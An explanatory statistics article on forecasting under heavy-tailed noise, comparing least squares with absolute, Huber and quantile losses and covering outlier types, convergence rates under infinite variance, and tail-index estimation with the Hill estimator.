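# Forecasting with heavy-tailed noise: why least squares becomes unreliable and how absolute, Huber and quantile losses limit the damage

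## Forecast errors, heavy tails and loss functions

Robust forecasting methods are designed for predicting a series when some of the errors are far larger than the rest. A program fits a forecasting model (say, for tomorrow's exchange rate or the next hour's visits to a website) by choosing the coefficients that give the smallest total penalty for errors in forecasting past values. Since the early nineteenth century the usual penalty has been the square of the error, and this method is called least squares. It works very well when the errors are all of roughly similar size. But if one error is a hundred times larger than the others, its square is ten thousand times larger than theirs, and the fitted model may mostly reflect that one observation. The main alternatives are the absolute error, the Huber loss and the quantile loss, which grow more slowly as the error increases.

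### The error, the model and the loss

A forecast error is the actual value minus the forecast, eₜ = yₜ − ŷₜ, so a positive error means that the forecast was too low. (Statisticians say "residual" for the same difference when yₜ was among the data behind the fit.)

Much of the theory concerns one simple model, the autoregression (AR), which forecasts a series from its own past values:

yₜ = c + φ₁yₜ₋₁ + φ₂yₜ₋₂ + … + φₚyₜ₋ₚ + eₜ

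The constant c and the φs are the coefficients to estimate, and p, the order, is the number of past values used. The last term, eₜ, is the innovation, the part of the new value that the past does not account for. One autoregression in *TailedTS* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from hourly Wikipedia page views, includes lags of up to 168 hours so that it can use the value from the same hour a week earlier.

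A loss function ρ assigns a penalty to each error, and fitting minimises the sum of the penalties. The derivative of ρ is the score function ψ, which measures how strongly each error influences the estimate. If the forecast is a constant m, the best m satisfies Σψ(yₜ − m) = 0, so the positive and negative influences cancel. An autoregression has one such equation for each coefficient, and in the equations for the lag coefficients φ, each ψ term is multiplied by a past value of the series. An extreme past value can therefore distort the fit even if ψ itself stays small.

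With u for the error, the four losses are:

- Squared loss: ρ(u) = ½u², with ψ(u) = u.
- Absolute loss: ρ(u) = |u|, with ψ(u) = 1 for positive errors and −1 for negative ones. At exactly zero the slope jumps, and any pull between −1 and 1 is allowed.
- Huber loss with threshold δ: ρ(u) = ½u² while |u| ≤ δ, and δ|u| − ½δ² beyond that. Here ψ(u) = u up to the threshold, then stays at δ or −δ.
- Quantile loss (also "pinball loss") at level τ, a number between 0 and 1: ρ(u) = τu for positive errors and (τ − 1)u for negative ones, with ψ(u) = τ or τ − 1.

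Of the squared, absolute, Huber and quantile losses, only squared loss has an unbounded derivative ψ, so an error of 1,000 has a thousand times as much influence on the fit as an error of 1. Under absolute loss the two errors have equal influence, and under Huber loss with δ = 2 the larger error has twice as much.

The −½δ² in the Huber formula makes the two pieces join smoothly. With a very large δ the loss is practically the squared loss, and with a very small δ it behaves like a scaled-down absolute loss. Quantile loss at τ = ½ is half the absolute loss, while at τ = 0.75 a forecast that is too low incurs three times the loss of one that is too high by the same amount. Constant factors, such as the half at τ = ½, don't change which forecast minimises the sum, but they do make formulas differ between sources. Chen and colleagues, for instance, write the Huber loss as exactly twice the version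 above.

### Seven numbers

Take the values 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12 and 100, and look for the best constant forecast.

| Loss | Best forecast | Best forecast if 100 becomes 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | 22.9 | 151.4 |
| Absolute | 10 | 10 |
| Huber, δ = 2 | 10.4 | 10.4 |

The forecast that minimizes squared loss is the mean, 160/7 ≈ 22.9, which is more than ten units from all seven values. Even with the forecast shifted this far towards the 100, that one value accounts for about 86% of the sum of squared errors.

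Minimizing absolute loss gives the median, which is 10 here. Three values lie above 10 and two lie below, leaving a net pull of +1, which the two values equal to 10 can balance with a pull of −1. More generally, Koenker (2017) notes in *Quantile regression 40 years on* that probability mass above the median can move without changing it, as long as none crosses to the other side. Changing 100 to 1,000 therefore leaves the median at 10.

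For the Huber loss, try m = 10.4. The errors are −2.4, −1.4, −0.4, −0.4, 0.6, 1.6 and 89.6. Capping them at ±2 gives the pulls, which sum to zero:

−2 − 1.4 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.6 + 1.6 + 2 = 0

The pulls of the 8 and the 100 both reach the cap in opposite directions and cancel, leaving the average of the middle five values, 52/5 = 10.4. If the 100 becomes 1,000, its error grows to 989.6 but its pull is still 2.

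A forecast can still depend on the largest value even when ψ is bounded. With only seven numbers, the 0.9-quantile is the largest one, so under quantile loss with τ = 0.9 the best constant forecast is 100, and it rises to 1,000 if the last value does. A forecast of 10 is also not always better than 22.9. If the numbers are a week of real daily sales, someone stocking for the whole week needs 160 units, but forecasting 10 a day gives only 70.

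Fitting by least absolute errors is older than least squares. In 1757, according to *On Boscovich's Estimator* (1985), Roger Boscovich proposed fitting a line by minimising the sum of absolute errors, with the condition that the errors average zero. Koenker recounts in *Quantile Regression* that Boscovich was trying to work out the flattening of the earth from five measurements of a degree of latitude. Peter Huber introduced the Huber loss in 1964, and Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, extended the absolute-error fit from the median to the other quantiles.

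### Heavy tails

The 100 in the example might be a freak. The harder case is a process that keeps producing such values. Errors are heavy-tailed if, for large x,

P(|error| > x) ≈ C·x^(−α)

The constant C sets how common large errors are, and the exponent α, the tail index, sets how quickly they become rarer with size. With α = 1.5, errors beyond 2x are about 2.8 times rarer than errors beyond x, whether x is 10 or 10,000. With Gaussian errors (the bell curve), this ratio grows with x. Errors beyond four standard deviations are about 700 times rarer than errors beyond two, and errors beyond eight are about 50 billion times rarer than errors beyond four.

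The tail index α also determines which averages exist. The expected value of |error|^k is the area under the curve P(|error|^k > x), which falls like x^(−α/k) for large x. This area is finite only if α/k is above 1, so k must be below α. The variance (k = 2) is therefore finite when α is above 2 and infinite when it is below 2, and the mean (k = 1) does not exist when α is below 1. When α is between 1 and 2, the mean exists but the variance is infinite, and much of the work on infinite-variance forecasting concerns this range. Kurz-Kim and Loretan, in *A Note on the Coefficient of Determination in Models with Infinite Variance*, restrict themselves to this range partly because estimates of α for exchange rates and stock prices are generally above 1.5. Since 1.5 is only a lower limit, α could also be above 2, so it remains open whether such series have infinite variance.

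The standard model of infinite-variance noise is the stable distribution. A distribution is stable if the sum of n independent draws has the same shape as a single draw, apart from a shift and a stretch. The stretch is n^(1/α) for some α between 0 and 2. At α = 2 the distribution is Gaussian and the stretch is √n. At α = 1 the symmetric case is the Cauchy distribution, and the stretch is n. Dividing by n to get the average cancels this stretch, so the average of a thousand Cauchy errors is as spread out as one Cauchy error. For α between 1 and 2, averaging reduces the spread more slowly than it does with Gaussian noise, and least squares estimates improve more slowly in a similar way.

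The letter α here denotes both the parameter of a stable distribution and the tail index. The two are equal when α is below 2, but not at α = 2, where the distribution is Gaussian and its tails fall faster than any power. Only distributions outside the stable family can have a tail index above 2. Student's t with three degrees of freedom, for example, has a tail index of 3 and a finite variance.

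The usual justification for assuming that noise follows a stable distribution is the generalised central limit theorem. The ordinary theorem says that sums of many small independent effects with finite variance tend towards a Gaussian. If the effects have infinite variance and their suitably rescaled sum converges to a distribution, that distribution is stable. *A self-supervised learning approach for denoising autoregressive models with additive noise* (2025), for example, adopts stable noise for this reason. The argument is good when the error term really is a sum of many independent influences, but weaker when one identifiable event causes each spike.

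### Infinite variance and very large variance

Only a distribution can have infinite variance, since any finite list of numbers has a finite sample variance. Real quantities also have upper limits. A web page, for example, cannot have more visitors in an hour than there are people online. In practice, infinite variance shows up as a sample variance that does not converge as more data arrive. Kurz-Kim and Loretan use the result that, for stable errors, the sum of n squared errors grows like n^(2/α), so the sample variance grows like n^(2/α − 1). With α = 1.5, a thousand times more data typically makes the sample variance ten times larger.

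Suppose instead that 99% of errors come from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and the other 1% from a Gaussian with standard deviation 100. The variance is finite, about 101, and every higher moment exists. The textbook theory of least squares therefore applies with enough data, but it is not much use with fifty observations. About 60% of samples that size contain no error from the wide component and have a variance near 1, while a single error of 100 raises the sample variance to around 200.

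Those fifty observations alone are not enough to tell whether the true variance is infinite or merely very large, and a least-squares fit would have much the same trouble either way. The distinction starts to matter with long records, because the sample variance eventually settles if the true variance is finite, though this may take a long time. For tail indices between 2 and 4, the variance is finite but the fourth moment is not, and estimates of the variance remain erratic even in large samples. Estimating α does not readily settle whether the variance is finite either. Kurz-Kim and Loretan warn that when α is just below 2, a precise estimate may require a very large sample.

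### Impulsive noise and two kinds of outlier

Engineers call noise impulsive when it is mostly small but has occasional very large spikes. The classic example is a radio during a thunderstorm, which hisses steadily and cracks loudly at each lightning strike. The term describes how a series looks and does not imply a power law. The mixture of two Gaussians above is impulsive, though its tails are not heavy in the strict sense.

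In the 2024 Wikipedia data of Chen and colleagues, about 5% of pages drew over 70% of the views. That figure compares pages with one another, so by itself it reveals little about the hour-to-hour errors in forecasting any one page. The most-read pages also had weaker daily and weekly rhythms than the less-read ones, which is more relevant to those errors. Chen and colleagues suggest that special events may be the reason for the weaker rhythms.

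For forecasting, a spike's size matters less than what happens after it. For example, a one-lag autoregression, yₜ = 0.5yₜ₋₁ + eₜ, might start at zero and have a spike of size 80 hit its second value, with no other noise.

- Innovation outlier: 0, 80, 40, 20. The shock is real, enters through eₜ, and the series carries it forward.
- Additive outlier: 0, 80, 0, 0. Only the recorded value is wrong, and later values do not reflect it.

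Pena (1984), in *Influential Observations in Time Series*, traces the distinction between additive and innovation outliers to work by Fox in 1972. He describes an additive outlier as the effect of an outside cause, such as a gross recording error, and an innovation outlier as a change in the unobserved forces that drive the series. How long the effect of an innovation outlier lasts depends on the model. If the coefficient were 1 instead of 0.5, the first series would be 0, 80, 80, 80 and stay at 80.

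The two kinds affect a fit very differently. With the true coefficient, the one-step forecast errors are 80, 0 and 0 in the first series. In the second they are 80, −40 and 0, because the model wrongly expects half of the false 80 to persist. One bad record has produced two bad errors, and in an autoregression of order p it can produce p + 1. Least squares without a constant estimates the coefficient as Σyₜ₋₁yₜ / Σyₜ₋₁². For the first series that is 4,000/8,000 = 0.5, the true value, because the two observations after the shock decay exactly as the model predicts. For the second it is 0/6,400 = 0. Pena shows that, in general, a growing additive outlier pulls all the estimated autoregressive coefficients towards zero, until the series looks like pure noise.

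Forecasters need later values to tell a real shock from a recording error. Chen and Liu (1993), in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, point out that the two cannot be distinguished at the last observation in a series, which is the one a forecaster relies on most. If the latest value is 80, the right forecast for the next one is 40 if the shock was real and 0 if it was a recording error.

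## Why least squares fails when errors have infinite or very large variance

In the one-lag example with a real shock of 80, least squares recovered the true coefficient exactly. Autoregressions are unusual in that a large shock can improve the estimate. In an ordinary regression with well-behaved inputs, a large error only makes the estimate worse, and how much worse depends on the tail index α.

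### The slope error in an ordinary regression

Take the model yₜ = θxₜ + uₜ, where xₜ might be the temperature and yₜ the demand for electricity, and the error uₜ is independent of the inputs. Least squares estimates the slope as θ̂ = Σxₜyₜ / Σxₜ². Substituting the model for yₜ gives the estimation error:

θ̂ − θ = Σxₜuₜ / Σxₜ²

Suppose the inputs keep varying within a fixed range. The denominator then grows in proportion to the number of observations, n, so how fast the slope error shrinks depends on how fast the numerator grows. If the errors have finite variance, the positive and negative ones largely cancel and the numerator grows like √n. The slope error therefore shrinks like √n/n, or 1/√n.

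When α is between 1 and 2, the errors cancel less well and the numerator grows like n^(1/α). The largest error grows just as fast, because about nCx^(−α) of the n errors exceed x in size, and this number falls to one when x reaches (Cn)^(1/α). One observation can therefore be comparable to the whole sum, however long the record. With 10,000 Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1, the sum is typically around 100 and the largest error is about 4. With α = 1.5 and C = 1, both are typically in the hundreds.

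Dividing n^(1/α) by n gives a slope error that shrinks like 1/n^(1−1/α). Statisticians call n^(1−1/α) the convergence rate.

| α | Convergence rate | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Gaussian) | n^0.5 | 4 times as much |
| 1.5 | n^0.33 | 8 times |
| 1.2 | n^0.17 | 64 times |
| 1.1 | n^0.09 | 2,048 times |
| 1 | none | more data do not help |

When α is below 1, the estimate gets worse as data accumulate. At α = 0.8, for example, sixteen times as much data doubles the typical error.

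The sample mean is the least squares estimate when every xₜ equals 1, so it has the same slow rate. In this case the slow rate is not really specific to least squares. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) reviews a result for distributions with a finite moment of order p, where 1 < p ≤ 2. For any estimator of the mean, there is such a distribution on which the error shrinks no faster than 1/n^(1−1/p). Since p can be anything below α, this is practically the rate of the sample mean.

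Least absolute deviations (LAD) still converges at the usual √n rate in the same regression, as long as the errors are reasonably dense around their median. At α = 1.5, going from 1,000 to 100,000 observations shrinks the typical least-squares error by a factor of about 4.6 and the typical LAD error by a factor of 10. This is consistent with the lower bound for estimating the mean, because LAD estimates a median. The two coincide when the errors are symmetric. If the errors are skewed but independent of the inputs, the mean and median differ by a constant, so the two methods estimate the same slope but different intercepts. Anyone who needs the mean, perhaps to forecast a total, is still subject to the slow rate unless the errors are symmetric.

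### The Gauss–Markov theorem and the best linear estimator

The usual argument for least squares is the Gauss–Markov theorem. If the errors are uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal finite variance, least squares has the smallest variance of all linear unbiased estimators. A linear estimator is a weighted sum Σwₜyₜ whose weights depend only on the inputs. If the error variance is infinite, every linear unbiased estimator also has infinite variance, so we can't use variance to rank them.

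It is still possible to compare how spread out the estimators are. For symmetric stable errors with α above 1, the estimation error Σwₜuₜ is itself stable, with a scale proportional to (Σ|wₜ|^α)^(1/α). The estimator is unbiased if Σwₜxₜ = 1. Minimising the scale under this constraint gives weights proportional to |xₜ|^(1/(α−1)), with the sign of xₜ:

θ̂ = Σ sign(xₜ)|xₜ|^(1/(α−1)) yₜ / Σ|xₜ|^(α/(α−1))

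Blattberg and Sargent (1971) introduced this estimator in *Regression with Non-Gaussian Stable Disturbances*. It requires knowing α, and at α = 2 it is the same as least squares.

Suppose that nine observations have x = 1 and a tenth has x = 3. Least squares and the Blattberg–Sargent estimator both take a weighted average of the ten ratios yₜ/xₜ. Least squares uses weights proportional to x², so the tenth observation gets half the total weight. The Blattberg–Sargent estimator gives it 75% at α = 1.5 and about 99% at α = 1.2. The extra weight helps because an error at x = 3 changes the ratio by only a third as much as the same error at x = 1, and averaging the other nine ratios does little to reduce their error when the tails are this heavy. Compared with least squares, the spread of the estimate falls by about 7% at α = 1.5 and 28% at α = 1.2.

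These gains are modest, and they come from relying almost entirely on one input value, which is dangerous if that value might be wrong. When all the inputs have the same size, the estimator reduces to least squares, so the sample mean remains the best linear estimator of the mean. With well-behaved inputs, the convergence rate also stays at n^(1−1/α). The main handicap is that a linear estimator's weights cannot depend on which errors turn out to be large, a restriction that LAD and Huber estimates avoid because they are not linear. Kurz-Kim and Loretan note that the large-sample efficiency of least squares goes to zero as α falls to 1.

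### Finite but very large variance

If the variance is finite, the Gauss–Markov theorem applies again and least squares converges at the √n rate, but it can still be very inefficient. In the earlier mixture of two Gaussians, least squares needs about 63 times as many observations as LAD for the same large-sample accuracy.

Variance can also be a misleading guide to accuracy, because an estimator that is nearly always close may occasionally miss by a long way. Suppose the data are n independent draws from a distribution with variance v, and we accept a probability q of a larger miss (q = 0.001 for 99.9% confidence). Chebyshev's inequality then limits the sample mean's miss to √(v/(nq)). In *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, Catoni (2010) proved that for small q, some distribution with variance v produces misses of almost this size with probability q. He also constructed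 an estimator whose miss, with the same confidence, is at most about √(2v·ln(2/q)/n) for every distribution with variance v when n is large.

In units of the standard error, √(v/n), the limits are:

| Confidence | Sample mean, worst case | Catoni's estimator, worst case | Sample mean, Gaussian data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 99.9% | 31.6 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| 99.99% | 100 | 4.5 | 3.9 |

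Each tenfold reduction in q, the allowed probability of a larger error, multiplies the sample mean's worst-case error by √10, while the limit for Catoni's estimator increases only slightly. Small values of q matter in practice because someone who estimates a baseline for each of a thousand products should expect a one-in-a-thousand error in about one of them.

For n = 1,000 and v = 1, suppose each observation is zero except for a one-in-a-million chance of being 1,000 or −1,000. The variance is 1,000² divided by a million, which is 1. About one sample in a thousand contains a nonzero value, and its mean is off by 1, which is 31.6 times the standard error of 0.0316. The other 999 samples contain only zeros, so nobody could tell from them that such large values are possible.

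Catoni's estimator m solves Σψ(s(yᵢ − m)) = 0, where ψ(z) = ln(1 + z + z²/2) for positive z and ψ(−z) = −ψ(z). The function ψ is close to z for small values and grows only logarithmically for large ones. The constant s depends on v, n and the confidence required. In this example, damping begins at about eight standard deviations, and the value of 1,000 moves the estimate by about 0.07 instead of 1. The point where damping begins rises with the sample size, so the estimator converges to the mean, whereas a Huber estimate with a fixed threshold generally converges to a value between the mean and the median if the data are skewed.

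Catoni's method needs the variance or an upper limit on it. Catoni also gives a version for unknown variance, but its error limit is roughly twice as large. Median-of-means, which Lugosi and Mendelson describe, doesn't need the variance. It splits the data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. For 99.9% confidence, their theorem uses 56 blocks and guarantees an estimate within about 15 standard errors of the true mean. That limit is much looser than Catoni's but half the sample mean's worst case.

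These worst cases are not typical. The bad distribution above was designed for a sample of exactly 1,000, and for any fixed distribution with finite variance, the sample mean's disadvantage in this comparison fades as n grows. If the fourth moment is also bounded, Catoni finds that the sample mean behaves roughly as it would with Gaussian data up to a confidence level of about 1 − 1/n, with much larger errors only beyond that. But the problem also occurs in less artificial examples. In his experiments with mixtures of two or three Gaussians, the new estimators made confidence intervals more than 25% narrower at realistic sample sizes, from 100 to 2,000.

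*A generalized Catoni's M-estimator under finite α-th moment assumption* (2020) extends the comparison to data with infinite variance but a finite moment of some order between 1 and 2. The sample mean's estimation error then grows even faster as the required confidence increases. For noise with a stable distribution, the estimation error exceeded with probability q grows like q^(−1/α) as q shrinks. At α = 1.5, the estimation error exceeded one time in ten thousand is about 4.6 times the one exceeded one time in a thousand, compared with √10 ≈ 3.2 times in Catoni's worst case for finite variance.

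### Heavy-tailed inputs

Everything so far assumes well-behaved inputs. If the inputs are heavy-tailed too, with the same α below 2 as the errors, both sums in the slope error grow differently. Σxₜ² now grows like n^(2/α), just as a sum of squared errors does, and outpaces n. The product of an independent input and error has a slightly heavier tail than either one: for exact power laws, P(|xu| > z) falls like z^(−α)·ln z. The numerator Σxₜuₜ therefore grows like (n·ln n)^(1/α). Dividing one by the other gives a convergence rate of

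(n / ln n)^(1/α)

This rate is faster than √n in large samples. An extreme input xₜ makes the slope's contribution θxₜ very large, while the error uₜ stays its usual size, so the slope is easy to estimate.

Sources disagree about this rate. Kurz-Kim and Loretan give n^(1−1/α) for inputs and errors that share the same α. Davis and Resnick (1984), in *More Limit Theory for the Sample Correlation Function of Moving Averages*, scale sums of squares and sums of products separately, each by its own tail size, which gives a faster rate when inputs and errors are independent. The slower rate, n^(1−1/α), is correct for well-behaved inputs.

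When variance is infinite, least squares can fail if the input and the regression error are not independent. *Regression and autoregression with infinite variance* (Kanter and Steiger, 1974) shows that when two variables are built from the same heavy-tailed shocks, the least-squares slope need not converge to any constant. For example, let A and B be independent draws from the same symmetric distribution, with α between 1 and 2, and use A + B to predict A. By symmetry, the best prediction of A is half the input, so the true slope is ½. The least-squares slope is approximately ΣA² / (ΣA² + ΣB²), because the cross-products are comparatively small. With finite variance, the two sums of squares become nearly equal and the ratio settles at ½. With infinite variance, a few huge values dominate each sum, and the ratio stays random between 0 and 1 however large the sample. A huge A makes both the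 input and the regression error huge, which pulls the estimated slope away from ½.

### Why autoregressions fare better

In the autoregression yₜ = φyₜ₋₁ + eₜ, the input is the previous value of the series. It consists of earlier innovations, so it has the same tail index as the new innovation but is independent of it. These conditions give the faster rate if the series is stationary, which here means that φ lies between −1 and 1.

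The earlier shock of 80, with φ = 0.5 and ordinary innovations of standard deviation 1, shows how much a single shock can help in estimating φ. In the formula for the estimation error, Σyₜ₋₁eₜ / Σyₜ₋₁², the shock and its echoes add 80²/(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 8,530 to the denominator. Their products with later ordinary innovations add only about 80/√(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 92 to the numerator, so the error from this episode is about 92/8,530, or 0.011. Measuring φ as precisely from ordinary innovations alone would take about 80² = 6,400 observations.

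Kanter and Steiger proved that least squares is consistent in stationary autoregressions with infinite-variance innovations, so the estimates converge to the true coefficients. Hannan and Kanter showed in 1977 that the error shrinks faster than n^(−1/b) for every b above the tail index α. Davis and Resnick's *Limit Theory for the Sample Covariance and Correlation Functions of Moving Averages* (1986) derived the limiting distribution. For a one-lag model, the suitably scaled estimation error behaves like a ratio of two independent stable variables with indices α and α/2. This distribution is far from normal, so the usual t-tests do not apply.

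The logarithm in the rate comes from pairs of large innovations that happen to fall close together, whose product enters the numerator. A loss with a bounded ψ replaces eₜ in the numerator by ψ(eₜ), so at most one factor in each product can be extreme. The numerator then grows like n^(1/α), without the logarithm, and the rate improves to n^(1/α). Davis, Knight and Liu (1992), in *M-estimation for autoregressions with infinite variance*, derived limiting distributions for LAD, under a condition on how the innovations are distributed near zero, and for M-estimates with sufficiently smooth losses. (An M-estimate minimises a sum of losses; least squares, LAD and Huber estimates are all examples.)

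*Maximum likelihood estimation for α-stable autoregressive processes* (Andrews, Calder and Davis, 2009) lists the convergence rates of several estimators. The last two columns below give these rates for α = 1.5, ignoring constant factors. A larger number means a smaller error.

| Estimator | Rate in a stationary autoregression | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (n / ln n)^(1/α) | 28 | 423 |
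| LAD | n^(1/α) | 100 | 2,154 |
| Maximum likelihood with stable noise | n^(1/α) | 100 | 2,154 |
| Weighted LAD | √n | 32 | 316 |

LAD and maximum likelihood estimates converge at the same rate but have different limiting distributions. Andrews and colleagues cite simulations in which maximum likelihood tends to be more efficient than LAD, even when the noise is heavy-tailed but does not follow a stable distribution.

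Weighted LAD gives less weight to observations that follow extreme values, even though these are the most useful for estimating φ. On these figures, it becomes less accurate than plain least squares once n passes about 5,500, though the missing constants could change that threshold considerably. Its advantage is a normal limiting distribution. According to Akashi, Fokianos and Hirukawa (2026), in *Inference for Non-Stationary Heavy Tailed Time Series*, Ling introduced the method in 2005 because the limiting distribution of ordinary LAD is so complicated.

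### Where the advantage stops

Only the lag coefficients converge at the fast rates. The constant c multiplies an input that always equals 1, so estimating it is much like estimating a mean. Liu and Liu (2018), in *Limit theory for an AR(1) model with intercept*, examined the borderline case in which the variance is infinite but the sample variance grows more slowly than any power of n. For a stationary series, the lag coefficient still converged at the usual √n rate, and only the constant converged more slowly. When α is between 1 and 2, the gap between the two rates is much wider because the constant converges at n^(1−1/α). At α = 1.5 and n = 100,000, the rate is 46 for the constant and 423 for the lag coefficient. A least-squares autoregression may therefore describe very well how a series decays after a shock but be noticeably wrong about the level it returns to.

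The coefficients must also stay constant over the whole record. If they drift, an enormous shock from five years ago gives a precise measurement of a coefficient that no longer applies. Akashi and colleagues handle slow drift by fitting weighted LAD within a moving window. Their theory applies only if the window becomes a smaller share of the record as the record grows, which keeps the convergence rate below n^(1/3), or 46 at n = 100,000.

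If φ = 1, the series is a random walk. It has a unit root, the property that makes its shocks permanent. Σyₜ₋₁² then grows like n^(1+2/α) and Σyₜ₋₁eₜ like n^(2/α), so least squares converges at the very fast rate n. An estimator with a bounded ψ converges even faster, at rate n^(1/2+1/α), because Σyₜ₋₁ψ(eₜ) grows only like n^(1/2+1/α). At α = 1.5 and n = 1,000, the two rates are 1,000 and about 3,160. *Asymptotic Theory for M-Estimates in Unstable AR(p) Processes with Infinite Variance Innovations* (2015) finds that a bounded ψ also gives faster convergence than least squares in higher-order autoregressions with a unit root.

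All of these results also assume that the large shocks are innovation outliers, because additive outliers pull the estimates towards zero.

### Good coefficients and bad forecasts

Even an excellent estimate of φ does not make the forecast errors small. Leaving out the constant, the error of a one-step forecast is

yₙ₊₁ − ŷₙ₊₁ = eₙ₊₁ + (φ − φ̂)yₙ

More data shrink the second term but not the first, which is the next innovation. Nobody can forecast it from past values, and its variance is infinite however well φ is estimated. The expected squared error is therefore infinite even for someone who knows φ exactly. It is also infinite for someone who ignores recent values and always forecasts the long-run mean, so it cannot be used to rank the two. Average squared errors on a test set will be unstable for the same reason.

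The model still improves forecasts. If φ = 0.5 and the innovations are stable with α = 1.5, knowing φ makes the typical forecast error about 25% smaller than when always forecasting the long-run mean. The expected absolute error, which is finite for α above 1, falls by the same proportion.

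## Before fitting: checking the tails and choosing the mean, the median or a quantile

How much of this matters for a particular series depends on the tail index α of its forecast errors, which can't be estimated without a model. The usual approach is to fit a provisional model, estimate α from its residuals, and then choose the loss for the final fit. Whether to forecast the mean, the median or another quantile can't be decided from the data alone, because it depends on how the forecast will be used.

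### Residuals and the raw series

The provisional fit should itself be robust, because the extreme values under investigation may have pulled a least-squares fit towards them. LAD is a convenient choice. For curved relationships, local LAD fits a separate line around each point. Yao (2002), in *Prediction and nonparametric estimation for time series with heavy tails*, shows that heavier tails don't change the order of magnitude of the local LAD estimate's variance, though they do for local least squares.

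The raw series is a poor guide to the tails of the errors because it mixes the errors with everything the model explains. Suppose a shop's sales are proportional to its heavy-tailed advertising spending, plus a Gaussian error. The sales are then heavy-tailed, but the residuals are Gaussian and least squares works very well. A regression doesn't always thin the tails. *Tail Dependence of Factor Models* compares 20 stocks with the residuals left after regressing each one on the market, and finds that in most cases the stock, the market and the residual could all have the same tail index α, although estimates of α are so noisy that they rarely rule this out.

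Changing volatility is harder to spot. Many financial models are of a type called GARCH, in which today's error variance depends on yesterday's variance and yesterday's squared error. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulates one with

σₜ² = 0.05 + 0.20Zₜ₋₁² + 0.75σₜ₋₁²

where each error Zₜ is Gaussian with variance σₜ². Someone who knew σₜ would never see anything but Gaussian noise. Over the whole record, however, a few turbulent stretches supply nearly all the large errors, and Zₜ has a power-law tail with an index a little above 4.

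The remedy is to divide each residual by an estimate of its current scale, from a GARCH model or from the typical size of recent residuals, and then estimate α again. *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series* (2024) does this for daily S&P 500 returns and gets a tail index of about 4.1, higher than for the raw returns, so volatility explains only part of the heaviness in that series. When rescaling removes most of the extremes, modelling the volatility will probably improve forecasts more than changing the loss.

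### The log-log plot and the Hill estimator

Taking logarithms of the power law P(|error| > x) = Cx^(−α) gives

ln P = ln C − α·ln x

so the tail is a straight line with slope −α when both axes are logarithmic. To draw it, sort the absolute residuals from largest to smallest and plot i/n against the i-th largest. A line that keeps bending downwards suggests tails lighter than any power law.

The Hill estimator, which Bruce Hill proposed in 1975, turns the same idea into a number. If the power law holds exactly above some threshold u, the logarithm of |error|/u averages 1/α among the errors beyond u. Using the (k+1)-th largest absolute residual as the threshold gives

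α̂ = k / Σ ln(x₍ᵢ₎ / x₍ₖ₊₁₎)

where x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th largest and the sum runs over the k largest.

Suppose the six largest absolute residuals are 40, 20, 16, 12, 10 and 8. With k = 5, the ratios to the threshold of 8 are 5, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1.25. Their logarithms are 1.61, 0.92, 0.69, 0.41 and 0.22 and sum to 3.85, so α̂ = 5/3.85 ≈ 1.30. With k = 4 the estimate is 1.46, and with k = 3 it is 1.50. The standard error is roughly α/√k, or about 0.6 for k = 5, so these residuals are compatible with anything from no mean to a finite variance. Real applications use dozens or hundreds of extremes.

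Choosing k is the main difficulty. *Regression estimator for the tail index* (2017) explains that a small k makes the estimate noisy, while a large k biases it by including ordinary values that don't follow the power law. Most people plot α̂ against k and look for a flat stretch. *Non-Normal Eigenvector Amplification in Multi-Dimensional Kesten Processes* (2025) instead uses an automatic rule, which fits a power law above every candidate threshold and keeps the threshold where the fitted and observed distributions are closest. Neither approach helps if the flat stretch is in the wrong place, as it can be for stable noise.

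The Hill formula also gives a number when the tail does not follow a power law. For Gaussian noise it gives about 4.7 from the largest 10% of absolute values and about 9 from the largest 1%. An estimate that keeps rising as k shrinks is a sign of light tails, but a single value of 4.7 looks like a plausible tail index. For this reason, *Asymptotic Properties of the Partition Function and Applications in Tail Index Inference* (2013) warns against using Hill plots to establish that tails are heavy. Estimating the two tails separately also helps, because the heavier one determines whether the variance is finite.

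In a stationary autoregression, the series and its innovations have the same tail index, so the raw series would give the right answer eventually. The disadvantage is that one shock produces a whole run of large values, which carry little separate information about α. For a one-lag model, the variance of the Hill estimate is larger by a factor of

(1 + |φ|^α) / (1 − |φ|^α)

With φ = 0.9 and α = 1.5 this is about 12.7, so 500 extremes from the raw series are about as informative as 40 from the residuals. Drees (2007), in *Some aspects of extreme value theory under serial dependence*, points out that this comparison is fair only if both estimates use the same k, and the best k may differ between them. He also warns that departures from the linear model too small for statistical tests to detect can ruin an estimate based on residuals. Computing both estimates takes little time, and a large disagreement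 between them suggests that the autoregression is wrong.

### Why α just below 2 is so hard to detect

Weron, in *Levy-stable distributions revisited*, simulated symmetric stable noise and applied the Hill estimator to samples of 10,000.

| True α | Hill estimate |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0–1.1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5–1.6 |
| 1.8 | 2.8–2.9 |
| 1.95 | 4.4–4.6 |

Stable distributions with α near 2 are almost Gaussian in the middle, and the power law appears only very far out. In between, the tail falls more steeply but looks straight on a log-log plot, so it can be mistaken for the power law. For α = 1.8, Weron's Hill plot was flat from k = 200 to 400, where k is the number of largest observations used, and gave an estimate of about 2.85, far above the true value. Only values of k below 50 gave estimates near 1.8, and with so few observations the standard error is at least 0.25. Kurz-Kim and Loretan attribute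 this to the share of probability in the power-law region, which shrinks to zero as α approaches 2.

Telling α = 1.8 from α = 2 takes roughly 800,000 observations, or 91 years of hourly data. Two standard errors, 2 × 1.8/√k, must be no more than 0.2, so k, the number of extremes used, must be at least about 320. In Weron's sample of a million, the estimate was good only within the largest 0.04% of values, and 320 is 0.04% of 800,000. *Monte Carlo-based tail exponent estimator* (2012) recommends a similar number, at least a million, based on simulations. For α = 1.95, Weron needed 100 million observations to get any estimates below 2, and then only from the most extreme 0.02%.

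A tail-index estimate near 3 from a few thousand residuals is therefore consistent with either infinite or finite variance. Student's t with three degrees of freedom, for example, has finite variance and a tail index of exactly 3. Fitting a complete stable distribution uses all the data and is much more precise, but Weron cautions that it can be more misleading than the Hill estimator if the noise is not stable.

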